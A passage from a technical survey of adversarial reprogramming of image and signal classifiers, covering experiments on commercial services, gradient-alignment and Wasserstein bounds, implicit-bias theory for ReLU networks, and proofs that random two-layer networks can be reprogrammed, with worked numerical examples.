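Accuracy fell by less than 3 points on each task when the method had no access to the weights. Reprogramming's advantage over fine-tuning may be smaller than it looks. On the autism task, the fine-tuned network did little better than always answering "no", which would be correct for about 51% of the people in the data. Two earlier methods designed for this task had reached 65.4% and 69.4%, which suggests that the fine-tuned network was a weak baseline. Zheng and colleagues conjectured that reprogramming does better on small data sets because it has fewer numbers to fit. This is plausible, but the frame for the autism task still had 148,203 numbers to fit with about 930 training examples.

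Tsai and colleagues then tried commercial services. Clarifai sold a content filter with five labels, such as "gore" and "drugs". After 23,800 queries, which cost $23.04, the reprogrammed filter classified autism with 67.3% accuracy. For eye damage, it reached 72.8% after 26,400 queries, which cost $31.68. They also used Microsoft's Custom Vision to train a traffic-sign classifier that they could only query. With ten directions and one pass through 930 training examples, reprogramming it for autism took 930 × 11 = 10,230 queries at 0.2 cents each, or $20.46. Its accuracy was 67.8% in their table and 69.15% in their text. With a single direction it was 48.2%, no better than guessing. The autism test set had only 104 examples, so the standard error is nearly 5 points. The better results are clearly above chance, but the test set is too small to rank settings with similar accuracy.

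A customer who pays for every query, including those for new brain scans, is not stealing computation. The remaining concern on such services is that someone might use a model for a purpose its provider forbids.

Tsai and colleagues presented their work mainly as a way to reuse good models where data are scarce. *Model Reprogramming* (Chen, 2022), an overview, takes this further, dropping "adversarial" from the name and treating the two mappings as extra layers around a frozen model. Chen recommends the method for fields that lack good models, provided the new task has no more input dimensions or labels than the original one. The same theory would therefore help both a hospital looking for a suitable source network and a company that wants to protect one.

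### Gradient alignment

Zheng and colleagues started from the fact that one program has to serve all inputs. For each new-task image i, let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the frame, and let g be the average of these gradients. If the program p is small, it changes the average loss by approximately p·g. Each entry of p has to lie between −1 and 1, so the best choice is −1 wherever g is positive and 1 wherever it is negative. The loss then falls by ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g. Zheng and colleagues therefore defined gradient alignment as

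r = ‖g‖₁ / (mean of ‖gᵢ‖₁)

For example, with a frame of two pixels, two images might have gradients g₁ = (3, −1) and g₂ = (−1, −1). Their sums of absolute values are 4 and 2, with a mean of 3. The average gradient is g = (1, −1), so ‖g‖₁ = 2 and r = 2/3. The best shared program is (−1, 1), which lowers the loss on the first image by 4 and leaves the loss on the second unchanged, an average reduction of 2. If each image could have its own program, the reductions would be 4 and 2, an average of 3. So r is the share of the possible improvement that remains when all images must use the same program, at least while the linear approximation holds.

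Alignment is perfect when no pixel has a positive gradient for one image and a negative one for another. Orthogonal gradients do not guarantee this, although Zheng and colleagues write that they do. Their example, (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), is perfectly aligned, but (1, 1) and (1, −1) are also orthogonal, and their average is (1, 0), which gives r = 1/2.

They measured alignment for fourteen pairings of a source network with a new task. The networks were AlexNet, EfficientNet and a small CNN, trained on photographs, Arabic digits or Chinese digits, or left untrained. For each pairing, they optimised a frame on 5,000 images and tested it on 1,000 others. Reprogramming from photographs to Chinese digits worked best, reaching 98.1% accuracy on EfficientNet. The small CNN trained on Chinese digits reached only 19.1% on Arabic digits, so a close resemblance between two tasks evidently does not help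 much. Larger frames raised AlexNet's accuracy on Arabic digits from 76.5% to 90.1% as the full image grew from 64 to 224 pixels across.

After reprogramming, alignment and accuracy had a correlation coefficient of 0.98. Alignment was between 19% and 21% where the attack had worked well, and between 3% and 6% where it had failed. Before reprogramming, the correlation was not statistically significant. Two failed attacks had by far the highest initial alignment, 92% and 93%. Both targeted networks trained on Chinese digits and used Arabic digits for the new task.

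In 2022, Englert and Lazić objected that the correlation with alignment after reprogramming was unsurprising, and they saw no clear way to use it to predict success. Anyone who has already optimised a program can measure its accuracy directly.

Successful reprogramming may also raise the alignment. An image that the reprogrammed network classifies correctly and confidently has a gradient close to zero, so the average depends mostly on the images it still gets wrong. If k images have gradients of similar size with unrelated signs, r is roughly 1/√k, which is 0.2 for 25 images and 0.05 for 400. Fewer errors would then raise the alignment even if alignment had not helped prevent them. The values are also not comparable across frame sizes. With the smallest frame, AlexNet reached its 76.5% on Arabic digits with a final alignment of 7.2%. With the full frame, an AlexNet trained on Arabic digits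 reached only 49.1% on Chinese ones, with an alignment of 9.1%.

High alignment at the start can also be misleading because, before reprogramming, the networks tended to assign all the new images to one or a few classes. If a network assigns every image a high probability of being the same Chinese digit, nearly all the images require the same correction, which is to lower that probability. Their gradients therefore align and the loss falls quickly, but the network is no better at distinguishing a 4 from a 7. As with a linear model, the program has only moved the threshold. Reprogramming depends on changes in how the network weighs its inputs, which a first-order approximation cannot capture.

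### A bound from speech recognition

Yang, Tsai and Chen (2021), in *Voice2Series*, reprogrammed networks that recognise spoken commands to classify other signals that vary over time, such as heart recordings. Their method was competitive on 19 of 30 tasks. To explain this, they stated an upper bound on the risk of the reprogrammed network. Risk here means the average distance between the probabilities a network gives and the correct answer, written as a list with 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. With K source labels, the bound is

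new-task risk ≤ original-task risk + 2√K · W₁

W₁ is a Wasserstein distance between two clouds of points. One cloud contains the network's raw scores, before they are converted to probabilities, for inputs from the original task. The other contains its raw scores for new-task inputs with the learned program added. W₁ is the smallest average distance the points of one cloud must move to match the other. If the clouds coincide, W₁ is zero, and the network should do the new task as well as the original one. Yang and colleagues concluded that reprogramming should work best when the source network is accurate and the program makes the network's scores for the new data resemble its scores for the original data.

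They proposed using the bound to assess different source networks and tasks, but W₁ depends on the learned program, so nobody can compute it before optimising one. The bound is also loose. The risk can never exceed √2, the distance between two different correct answers, and for the 35 commands in their main speech data the factor 2√K is about 11.8. The bound is therefore uninformative once W₁ exceeds 0.12, a small distance for raw scores. A large W₁ doesn't predict failure either, because the bound is only an upper limit and the actual risk may be lower. The bound also doesn't cover how many examples an attacker needs, which later theory such as *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (2026) addresses.

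More fundamentally, the inequality does not always hold. One counterexample is a two-label network that almost never errs on its original task, reprogrammed for a new task with the same inputs but with each correct answer decided by a coin toss. If the network gives the two labels probabilities of a and 1 − a, its distance from the correct answer is √2·(1 − a) or √2·a with equal chance, which averages to √2/2, or about 0.71. Every program has this risk, so a program of zeros is as good as any. With that program, the two clouds coincide and W₁ is zero, so the bound puts the new task's risk near zero when it is actually √2/2.

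The error comes from a lemma about two inputs drawn independently, one from each task. It limits the average difference between the network's outputs on them to 2√K · W₁. This limit is zero when both tasks have the same inputs, yet two random inputs usually get different outputs. Repairing the bound would require assuming that inputs with similar scores also have matching answers, but a theory of reprogramming has to explain whether a program can bring this about.

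## What gradient descent learns from separable data, 2018–2021

A program can only work with the source network's trained weights, so proving that no program will succeed at some task requires knowing those weights fairly exactly. For some training data they are predictable, even after thousands of steps of gradient descent. A series of papers showed where the weights end up if training goes on long enough, first for linear models, then in part for deep networks, and finally in detail for two-layer ReLU networks on orthogonally separable data. Englert and Lazić's protection result builds on this last case.

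### Weights that never stop growing

These papers mostly deal with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and take the sign of the model's output as its answer. An example's margin is its label times the output, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Training minimises the logistic loss, which for an example with margin m is

ln(1 + e^(−m))

The logistic loss on an example is ln 2, or about 0.69, when the margin is zero, and it approaches zero as the margin grows but never reaches it. When the data are linearly separable, some weights classify every training example correctly. Doubling those weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it. Gradient descent therefore keeps increasing their norm, whereas with squared error it could stop at an exact solution.

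The length of the weights doesn't affect the sign of the output, so only their direction affects the answers. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this direction converges to that of the maximum-margin vector ŵ, the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Its boundary between the classes lies as far as possible from the nearest training inputs. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, compute this vector by design, but the logistic loss contains no term that favours it.

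The tail of the loss explains this. For a large margin m, the loss is close to e^(−m), and an example's pull on the weights shrinks at the same rate. If one example has a margin of 5 and another a margin of 10, the first pulls about 148 times as hard. Once the weights have doubled, the margins are 10 and 20 and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margin, called support examples, influence the direction of the weights. The weights then become, up to a relatively small remainder, a sum of the support examples with positive coefficients, which is also the form of the maximum-margin vector.

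After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every data set. The gap between the current direction and the final one therefore shrinks like 1/log t. (In exceptional data sets it can be slower still, like log log t / log t.) Going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the gap, while the loss, which falls like 1/t, drops by a factor of a thousand. A training run can look finished long before the weights are close to their limit.

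Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, which their theorem does not cover. Between the 400th and 4,000th passes through the training data, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003. The length of the last layer's weights grew from 20.3 to 27.5, and the error on held-out images fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%. The loss on those images rose from 0.77 to 1.18, because longer weights also increase the probability the network assigns to its wrong answers.

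For the linear model, the final direction depends on the choice of algorithm but not on the starting point or the step size, as long as the steps are small enough. In one experiment, weights trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight separately, still did not point along the maximum-margin vector after two million epochs.

### What carries over to networks

Many nonlinear networks share the property that made the linear argument work. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. A two-layer ReLU network without biases has order 2, because doubling every weight doubles the output of each hidden neuron and the second layer doubles it again. Multiplying the weights by c never changes the sign of the output, so only their direction matters, as in the linear case.

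Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied what happens once the total training loss has fallen below a threshold, which is ln 2 for the logistic loss. A single misclassified example would contribute at least that much, so below the threshold the network classifies the whole training set correctly. From then on, they proved, the loss goes to zero and the weights grow without limit. Their direction approaches stationary points of the following problem, where θ stands for all the weights together:

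minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to every training example having a margin of at least 1

This is the problem that defines ŵ, with the network's output in place of w·x. Its stationary points are called KKT points, after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. A KKT point satisfies all the constraints, and, to first order, no small change to the weights would reduce their norm without violating a constraint. Only examples with a margin of exactly 1 constrain the weights at a KKT point, as the support examples do in a linear model.

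For a linear model, the only KKT point is the solution with the smallest norm, but a network can also have KKT points with larger norms. Suppose a two-neuron network must output at least 1 on the inputs (2, −1) and (−1, 2). If both neurons have input weights in the direction (1, 1), the smallest possible ½‖θ‖² is √2 (about 1.41), and no small change to the weights lowers it. If each neuron instead points along a different input and outputs 0 on the other, ½‖θ‖² can be as low as 2/√5 (about 0.89). Gradient descent has no general way to get from the first arrangement to the second. Lyu and Li thought convergence to KKT points was perhaps the best result anyone could prove without further assumptions.

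Their theorem left open whether the direction of the weights converges. Any direction to which the weights keep returning must be a KKT point, but the weights could still drift among several such directions forever. This can happen for some smooth homogeneous functions, on which the direction keeps circling during training. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled it out for networks built from the usual linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers. They proved that the path the direction traces has finite length, so the direction must converge to a single point. This property, called directional convergence, makes it meaningful to speak of the limit network, whose weights are given by the final direction.

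Both results hold for networks of any depth and width, and for any starting weights from which training brings the loss below the threshold. They exclude networks with skip connections and most biases, because these break homogeneity. However, Ji and Telgarsky found that the margins also settled down in a DenseNet, which has both.

A larger restriction is that, for ReLU networks, the theorems cover only gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Convergence is again slow. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST for 10,000 epochs at a constant step size, and its margin, adjusted for the length of the weights, was still rising slowly at the end. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ and the margin grew much faster.

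Convergence to a KKT point is not enough to prove that a network resists reprogramming, because networks at different KKT points can respond quite differently to an input combined with a program. A proof also needs the directions of the neurons.

### Data in which every input separates the classes

Phuong and Lampert (2021), in *The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data*, worked out those directions for orthogonally separable data, in which xᵢ·xⱼ is positive within a class and at most zero between classes. This means that two inputs of the same class are less than 90° apart and two inputs of different classes are at least 90° apart, whatever their lengths.

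Data are linearly separable if some vector w has positive inner products with all inputs in one class and negative inner products with all inputs in the other. In orthogonally separable data, every training input can serve as w, except that some inputs of the other class may be perpendicular to it.

Take the positive inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2) and the negative inputs (−1, 0) and (−2, 1). The inner products within the classes are

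- (2, 1)·(1, 2) = 4
- (−1, 0)·(−2, 1) = 2

and those between the classes are

- (2, 1)·(−1, 0) = −2
- (2, 1)·(−2, 1) = −3
- (1, 2)·(−1, 0) = −1
- (1, 2)·(−2, 1) = 0

The data are only just orthogonally separable, because of the zero in the last line. Phuong and Lampert describe such classes as lying in opposite orthants, the higher-dimensional version of quadrants. These four points fit that description only after the axes are rotated, since (−2, 1) is not in the quadrant opposite the two positive inputs.

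### Two directions, or nothing

The theorem of Phuong and Lampert concerns a two-layer ReLU network that trains by gradient flow on such data. Let v₁ be the shortest vector whose inner product with every positive input is at least 1, and v₋₁ the shortest vector whose inner product with every negative input is at least 1. These are the maximum-margin vectors of the two classes. As training time goes to infinity, each neuron has one of three fates. If its output weight aⱼ is positive, its input weights may align with v₁. If aⱼ is negative, they may align with v₋₁. Otherwise, its weights become negligible next to those of the other neurons. Up to scale, the network then computes

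u·max(0, v₁·x) − z·max(0, v₋₁·x)

where u and z are constants that are not negative. However wide the network was at the start, two neurons would be enough to compute this function.

The proof divides training into two phases. At the start, the weights are tiny, the outputs are close to zero, and each training example pulls on the weights with nearly the same strength. A neuron with a positive output weight (a "positive neuron") moves towards the positive inputs that switch it on and away from the negative ones. Inputs that leave it off have no effect on it.

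In the four-point example, all four inputs switch on a positive neuron that starts at a small multiple of (−1, 3). It moves in the direction

(2, 1) + (1, 2) − (−1, 0) − (−2, 1) = (6, 2)

This soon turns it away from the negative inputs until neither activates it. After that, only the positive inputs affect its updates, and it moves in the direction (2, 1) + (1, 2) = (3, 3).

Only the negative inputs activate a positive neuron that starts along (−1, 0), so it moves along (3, −1), away from both. The input (−2, 1) stops activating it first, and then (−1, 0) does too. The neuron then points along (0, −1), where none of the four inputs activates it. Its gradient is now zero, so its weights stay fixed and become negligible as those of the surviving neurons grow without limit.

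Orthogonal separability ensures that training doesn't undo this sorting. When the gradient from an input xᵢ moves a neuron, the neuron's response to another input xₖ changes in proportion to xᵢ·xₖ. Moving a positive neuron towards a positive input therefore raises its response to every positive input and never raises its response to a negative one. Moving it away from a negative input lowers its response to every negative input and never lowers its response to a positive one. So once a positive input activates a positive neuron, the neuron stays active on that input for the rest of training. The same holds for negative neurons with the classes exchanged.

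In the second phase, each surviving neuron is on for all the inputs of one class and off for those of the other. The network has therefore split into two parts that train independently, each linear on its own class, so existing theorems about linear networks give the maximum-margin direction. In the example, the two negative inputs are weighted equally in the gradient during the first phase, and the negative neurons turn towards (−1, 0) + (−2, 1) = (−3, 1). In the second phase, the input (−2, 1) has the larger margin, so its contribution to the gradient fades and the neurons slowly turn towards (−1, 0).

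Phuong and Lampert needed several assumptions besides orthogonal separability. The starting weights must be very small, because a pull of a given size turns a short vector much more than a long one. They must also be balanced, meaning that |aⱼ| equals the length of wⱼ for every neuron, which gradient flow then preserves. The support examples of each class must span the whole input space, so with d input coordinates each class needs at least d of them. Even then, the theorem holds only for almost all such data sets, and with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ over the random start, where k is the number of neurons. The bound allows for the chance that every neuron dies.

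They considered small initialization and orthogonal separability crucial and the other assumptions mostly technical. They were right that the spanning condition was not crucial, but Englert and Lazić later proved that small initialization is unnecessary too.

Wang and Pilanci (2021), in *The Convex Geometry of Backpropagation*, reached the same conclusion by a different method. They rewrote the margin problem for two-layer networks as a convex problem, which has no local minima worse than the best solution. The convex problem has separate vectors for each on/off pattern a neuron can have across the training inputs, and it minimises the sum of their lengths. In general, a KKT point of the original problem need not solve the convex one, as in the network whose two neurons both pointed along (1, 1). The inputs in that example, (2, −1) and (−1, 2), belong to the same class but have an inner product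 of −4, so they are not orthogonally separable. Wang and Pilanci proved that on orthogonally separable data, gradient flow from a small, balanced start reaches the best solution. They also state the result for more than two classes. Their proof adds to Phuong and Lampert's by showing that the two maximum-margin directions, where training stops, also fit the data with the smallest weights possible for a network of this kind.

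### The limit network for the four points

The vector v₁ = (a, b) must satisfy 2a + b ≥ 1 and a + 2b ≥ 1. Adding these constraints gives a + b ≥ 2/3, and the shortest vector that satisfies this is (1/3, 1/3). It meets both original constraints with equality, so v₁ = (1/3, 1/3) and both positive inputs are support examples.

For v₋₁ = (a, b), the constraints are −a ≥ 1 and −2a + b ≥ 1. The first requires a ≤ −1, so the vector has a length of at least 1. The vector (−1, 0) has this length and also satisfies the second constraint, since −2a + b = 2. So v₋₁ = (−1, 0), and the input (−2, 1) does not affect it.

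Up to scale, the limit network is

N(x) = max(0, v₁·x) − max(0, v₋₁·x)

| Input x | Class | v₁·x | v₋₁·x | N(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | positive | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | positive | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | negative | −1/3 | 1 | −1 |
| (−2, 1) | negative | −1/3 | 2 | −2 |

All four signs are correct, and each input activates only the neuron of its own class. The function has equal coefficients, u = z, because the shortest weights give each class a smallest margin of exactly 1. Phuong and Lampert did not determine u and z, and their theorem doesn't strictly apply here because the single negative support example (−1, 0) does not span the plane. Englert and Lazić's stronger theorem covers this example and determines the coefficients, provided that at the start some positive neuron is active for a positive input and some negative neuron is active for a negative input.

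Away from the training data, the limit network is crude. Both neurons are off and the output is zero throughout the wedge between the directions (1, −1) and (0, −1), which includes the input (1, −2). A network that has converged to this limit has only four on/off patterns across its neurons, however many remain.

A small change to the data can remove the guarantee. If the input (−2, 1) moves to (−2, 2), its inner product with (1, 2) becomes 2, and the data are no longer orthogonally separable. They are still linearly separable by the sign of the first coordinate. But moving a positive neuron away from (−2, 2) now lowers its response to (1, 2), a positive input. The sorting in the first phase can therefore go wrong, and Phuong and Lampert note that on less structured data ReLU neurons easily get stuck in a variety of directions. Even without the guarantee, training might still end at the same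 limit network, because v₁ and v₋₁ haven't changed.

Adding a bias to each neuron can have the same effect. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025), which studies the same kind of data, points out that a bias acts like a weight on an extra input coordinate that always equals 1, so it adds 1 to every inner product. If the inputs are long, the inner products between the classes are usually negative enough to stay negative after this change. But in the four-point example, (1, 2) and (−2, 1) are perpendicular, so their inner product becomes 1 no matter how much the data is scaled up.

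Phuong and Lampert also checked how well the theorem describes ordinary training. They drew random points in 20 dimensions and kept only the roughly one in a million that lay in one of two opposite orthants and passed one further test. They trained a network of 100 neurons on 500 such points by gradient descent on small batches, with a normal step size but starting weights scaled down by a factor of 20. After 500 epochs, the neurons lay almost exactly in a plane within the 20-dimensional space. Most had a correlation above 0.9 with the predicted maximum-margin vector, which is close agreement for a process that converges so slowly.

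A four-layer network with skip connections behaved similarly on the same data. In each layer, the weights lined up along two main directions. In the first layer, these again seemed to be the maximum-margin vectors, but Phuong and Lampert could not identify those in the middle layers. Their theorem does not extend to networks of this depth.

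## Networks with random weights can be reprogrammed, 2022

Englert and Lazić proved that an additive program can make an untrained two-layer network with random weights solve a simple two-class task with an accuracy as close to 100% as desired. The result requires inputs with enough coordinates and a network with no more neurons than the inputs have coordinates. The proof also shows how to construct the program. The neurons of an untrained network point in random directions, so a program can use many more combinations of directions than it can after long training on orthogonally separable data, when the surviving neurons share just two.

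### The random network and the Bernoulli task

The source network is a two-layer ReLU network without biases, with d input coordinates and k neurons. The entries of the input-weight vectors wⱼ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Each output weight aⱼ is independently 1/√k or −1/√k with equal probability. These sizes keep the signals at a moderate scale. For any input x of length √d, such as an image whose pixels are each 1 or −1, wⱼ·x follows the standard normal distribution.

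The new task is a Bernoulli task. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, introduced such tasks to study how many examples a classifier needs before it can withstand small adversarial changes. They modelled them on MNIST, where many pixels are almost fully black or white. In the version that Englert and Lazić use, a task has three parameters:

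- The direction φ is a corner of a hypercube, a list of d numbers that are each 1/√d or −1/√d. Its length is 1.
- The radius ρ is the length of the inputs.
- The class bias τ, which is above 0 and at most ½, determines the noise.

Each input has a label y, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is the vector yρφ with the sign of each coordinate flipped independently with probability ½ − τ. One class therefore consists of noisy copies of a black-and-white picture, and the other of noisy copies of its negative.

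With 10,000 pixels and τ = 0.05, each pixel flips with a probability of 45%. A copy from class 1 agrees with the picture on about 5,500 pixels, give or take 50. A single pixel is almost useless for telling the classes apart, but the number of pixels that agree is almost always above 5,000 for class 1 and below 5,000 for class −1. The inner product φ·x equals ρ times the difference between the share of pixels that agree and the share that disagree, so it is positive when more than 5,000 pixels agree and negative when fewer do. Its average is 2τρ for class 1 and −2τρ for class −1. The outsider therefore needs a program that gives the network's output the same sign as φ·x.

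### Silencing the unhelpful neurons

Some neurons already push the output in the right direction. A neuron with a positive output weight raises the output whenever it is on. If wⱼ·φ is also positive, the neuron tends to be on for inputs of class 1, where raising the output is correct. A neuron with a negative output weight and a negative wⱼ·φ tends to be on for class −1, where it correctly lowers the output. Englert and Lazić call a neuron "helpful" if aⱼ(wⱼ·φ) is positive and "unhelpful" if it is negative, since the neuron then tends to push the output the wrong way. Each neuron has an even chance of being helpful. Without a program, the two groups cancel out on average, so the output of a random network has no systematic relation to φ.

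The program silences the unhelpful neurons. Adding p to the input shifts what neuron j receives by wⱼ·p, and the outsider wants these shifts, p′ⱼ, to be

- 0 for every helpful neuron
- −√(d/|K⁻|) for every unhelpful neuron

where K⁻ is the set of unhelpful neurons and |K⁻| is their number. With the vectors wⱼ as the rows of a matrix W, the program has to satisfy

Wp = p′

This is a system of k equations with d unknowns, the entries of p. If k is at most d, the random rows of W are linearly independent with probability 1, so a solution exists for any choice of shifts. If k is larger than d, there is usually no exact solution, which is why the theorem limits the width of the network.

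Suppose the inputs have 10,000 pixels of 1 or −1 and the network has 100 neurons, 50 of them unhelpful. The program shifts the input to each unhelpful neuron by −√200, or about −14. The input from an image follows a standard normal distribution and practically never reaches 14, so these neurons stay off. The helpful neurons respond as if there were no program.

The program need not be especially large. Each of the |K⁻| nonzero shifts has square d/|K⁻|, so p′ has length √d. When k is much smaller than d, the matrix W barely changes lengths, so p is nearly as long as p′. In the example, the images have length 100, and the bounds Englert and Lazić use put the length of p between 88 and 115 with 99% probability. A typical entry of the program is therefore about as large as a pixel. Some entries will be larger, since the theorem does not restrict the program to legal pixel values.

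### A network with three neurons

Let φ = (1, 1, 1)/√3 and take three neurons with output weights of equal size, 1/√3:

- w₁ = (1, 0, 0) with a₁ > 0
- w₂ = (0, −1, 0) with a₂ < 0
- w₃ = (0, 0, 1) with a₃ < 0

The products aⱼ(wⱼ·φ) are positive for the first two neurons and negative for the third, so only the third is unhelpful. Its shift is −√(3/1) = −√3, and the other two shifts are 0. Solving w₁·p = 0, w₂·p = 0 and w₃·p = −√3 gives p = (0, 0, −√3).

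The table shows the network's output for all eight corners of the cube with ρ = 1. A plus sign stands for a coordinate of 1/√3 and a minus sign for −1/√3.

| Input x | Sign of φ·x | Output without program | Output with program |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+, +, +) | positive | 0 | 1/3 |
| (+, +, −) | positive | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| (+, −, +) | positive | −1/3 | 0 |
| (−, +, +) | positive | −1/3 | 0 |
| (+, −, −) | negative | 0 | 0 |
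| (−, +, −) | negative | 0 | 0 |
| (−, −, +) | negative | −2/3 | −1/3 |
| (−, −, −) | negative | −1/3 | −1/3 |

Without the program, the first and third neurons cancel on φ (the first row), so the output is zero. The program switches off the third neuron, and the network then classifies both φ and −φ correctly. Its output never has the wrong sign, but it is zero when the first two coordinates disagree. If each coordinate flips with a probability of 10% (τ = 0.4) and an output of zero counts as an error, the program raises the accuracy from 45% to 81%. Classifying by the sign of φ·x would give 97%. The program does worse because no remaining neuron responds to the third coordinate. Many helpful neurons with random weights would fill this gap.

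### Why the helpful neurons approximate φ·x

A neuron's response to an input has one part that depends on φ·x and another that does not:

wⱼ·x = (wⱼ·φ)(φ·x) + a remainder

The remainder comes from the component of x perpendicular to φ. For a helpful neuron, wⱼ·φ has the same sign as the output weight, so their product is positive. When the neuron is on, the part with φ·x therefore raises the network's output if φ·x is positive and lowers it if φ·x is negative. For any given input, these contributions all have the same sign, so their total grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

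The remainders are random and mostly cancel. A neuron is more likely to be on when its remainder is positive, so the remainders of active neurons are positive on average. But about half of the helpful neurons have positive output weights and add this surplus to the output, while the rest have negative output weights and subtract it. The remaining contribution behaves like a sum of random numbers with mean zero, which grows only with the square root of the number of terms.

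Averaged over the random weights, the total output of the helpful neurons works out at about

0.2 · √(k/d) · φ·x

and it typically deviates from this by about ρ/(2√d). Since φ·x is about 2τρ in size, the signal is roughly 0.8·τ·√k times as large as the noise. A wider network averages over more neurons and can therefore handle a smaller τ.

### The theorem and its conditions

The main result on random networks describes what happens as the number of input coordinates grows. Let the width k grow like d^A, the radius ρ no faster than d^B, and the difficulty 1/τ no faster than d^C, where A, B and C are constants between 0 and 1. Also let 1/τ grow without limit, however slowly. Englert and Lazić proved that the expected accuracy of the reprogrammed network is then as close to 100% as desired for large enough d, provided that

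B < 1 − A/2 and C < A/2

The expectation is over the random weights and the inputs. An unhelpful neuron gets a shift of about −√(2d/k), while its response to an input is typically about ρ/√d. The shift reliably dominates only if ρ is well below d/√k, which gives the condition on B. The condition on C ensures that τ√k grows, so the signal rises above the noise. Widening the network therefore lets it handle noisier tasks but limits it to shorter inputs.

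The exponents A = ½, B = ½ and C = ⅕ satisfy both conditions, since ½ is less than ¾ and ⅕ is less than ¼. With all constant factors set to 1, 10,000 input coordinates give 100 neurons and τ ≈ 0.16. With 100 million coordinates, there are 10,000 neurons and τ ≈ 0.025, so 47.5% of the coordinates flip. Treating the noise as normally distributed gives an accuracy of about 90% in the first case and 98% in the second. In this example, accuracy rises very slowly with the number of coordinates, even though the task gets harder.

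The proof uses cautious bounds that require larger networks than this estimate does. With the published constants, even for a task without any flips (τ = ½), the bound guarantees 90% only once the network has about 12,000 neurons and at least as many input coordinates. One helpful neuron of each sign is actually enough for that task if the unhelpful ones stay off, as in the three-neuron network. The theorem is therefore informative about how width, radius and noise trade off, but a poor guide to how large a network has to be.

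The same program also works for a Gaussian task, another model that Schmidt and colleagues studied, so the result does not require strictly black and white inputs. Each input is yρφ plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, where φ can be any vector of length 1. The noise has a length of about σ√d, so the ratio σ√d/ρ measures the task's difficulty. For the program to work, this ratio has to grow more slowly than √k, and both ρ and σ√d have to grow more slowly than d/√k.

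### Programs as biases

Choosing a separate shift for every neuron is equivalent to choosing the network's biases. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) later proved that if a network with fixed random weights is wide enough, learning its hidden biases is sufficient to approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Their proof also works by silencing neurons. Among the many random neurons, some happen to resemble those of a network that computes the desired function, and strongly negative biases switch off the rest.

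Williams and colleagues tested this with a single set of random weights for 32,000 neurons. They trained separate biases for each of seven image-classification tasks, and on most of them the network performed almost as well as a fully trained one of the same size. But the images had only 784 pixels, so an additive program would consist of 784 numbers, which cannot set 32,000 biases independently. Englert and Lazić's method works only when there are no more neurons than pixels, whereas the general result about biases requires extremely wide networks. It therefore remains unclear how much of this flexibility an outsider could use by changing only the input.

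### Why the theorem is not yet an attack

An outsider who follows the recipe needs the source network's weights to write down W, and the direction φ to find out which neurons are helpful. But anyone who knows φ can solve the task by computing the sign of φ·x. The attack would therefore be pointless as a way to steal computation, since computing the sign takes one inner product, while the source network computes k of them.

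Schmidt and colleagues showed that a single example x with label y is often enough to build a good classifier without knowing φ. With high probability, a linear classifier with weights y·x has an error of at most 1% if τ is at least a certain constant times d^(−1/4). The theorem on random networks also covers noisier tasks if k grows faster than √d. For these, averaging y·x over more examples to estimate φ would again give a good classifier without the network.

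The theorem therefore concerns expressivity. It proves that a good program exists for almost every random network of this kind, which earlier experiments with low scores had left open. The program is a fixed pattern that cannot compare an input with φ, so the network must make the comparison. Englert and Lazić did not prove that gradient descent would find such a program from labelled examples, or that one exists for deeper networks. *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* counts their work among the theories that apply only to particular source-model architectures.

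### Reprogramming untrained image classifiers

The experiments address both gaps, though without proofs. Englert and Lazić used gradient descent to find MNIST programs for six image-classification architectures with random weights, and reached accuracies of around 90% on five of the six. Their main change from earlier attempts was how they set up the batch-normalisation layers.

During training, such a layer records a running mean and variance of its inputs. When the trained network is in use, the layer subtracts the recorded mean and divides by the recorded standard deviation, which keeps signals at a sensible scale. An untrained network has no records, and the software that Englert and Lazić used defaults to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which makes the layers do nothing. The researchers instead passed one batch of 50 images of random noise through each network, let every layer record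 the mean and variance it received, and then froze everything. This step uses no labels or real images and leaves all the weights unchanged.

Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2020), in *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks*, offer a likely reason why this matters. In a deep random network without normalisation, the activations for different inputs gradually line up until their direction no longer depends on the input. They proved that batch normalisation prevents this in linear networks of any depth, under some technical conditions, and found the same in experiments with ReLU networks. When they trained ReLU networks on pictures of clothing, unnormalised networks with more than about ten layers learned essentially nothing, while normalised ones still did well with 32.

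The explanation fits the low scores of untrained networks in 2018 and 2021, but it is an inference. Daneshmand and colleagues normalised with statistics from the images being processed, not with frozen statistics from noise. Englert and Lazić report no runs with the default values, so it is unclear how much the new statistics contributed.

They combined images and programs in two ways. One is the frame of 2018, with the image in the centre of the program. The other enlarges the image to the full size of the program and blends the two:

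v · image + (1 − v) · program

The number v is the weight of the image. For both schemes they tried nine proportions of image to program, with five runs for each and new random weights in every run. That makes 540 programs per data set. They trained each program for 20 passes through the 60,000 training images and did not tune the optimiser.

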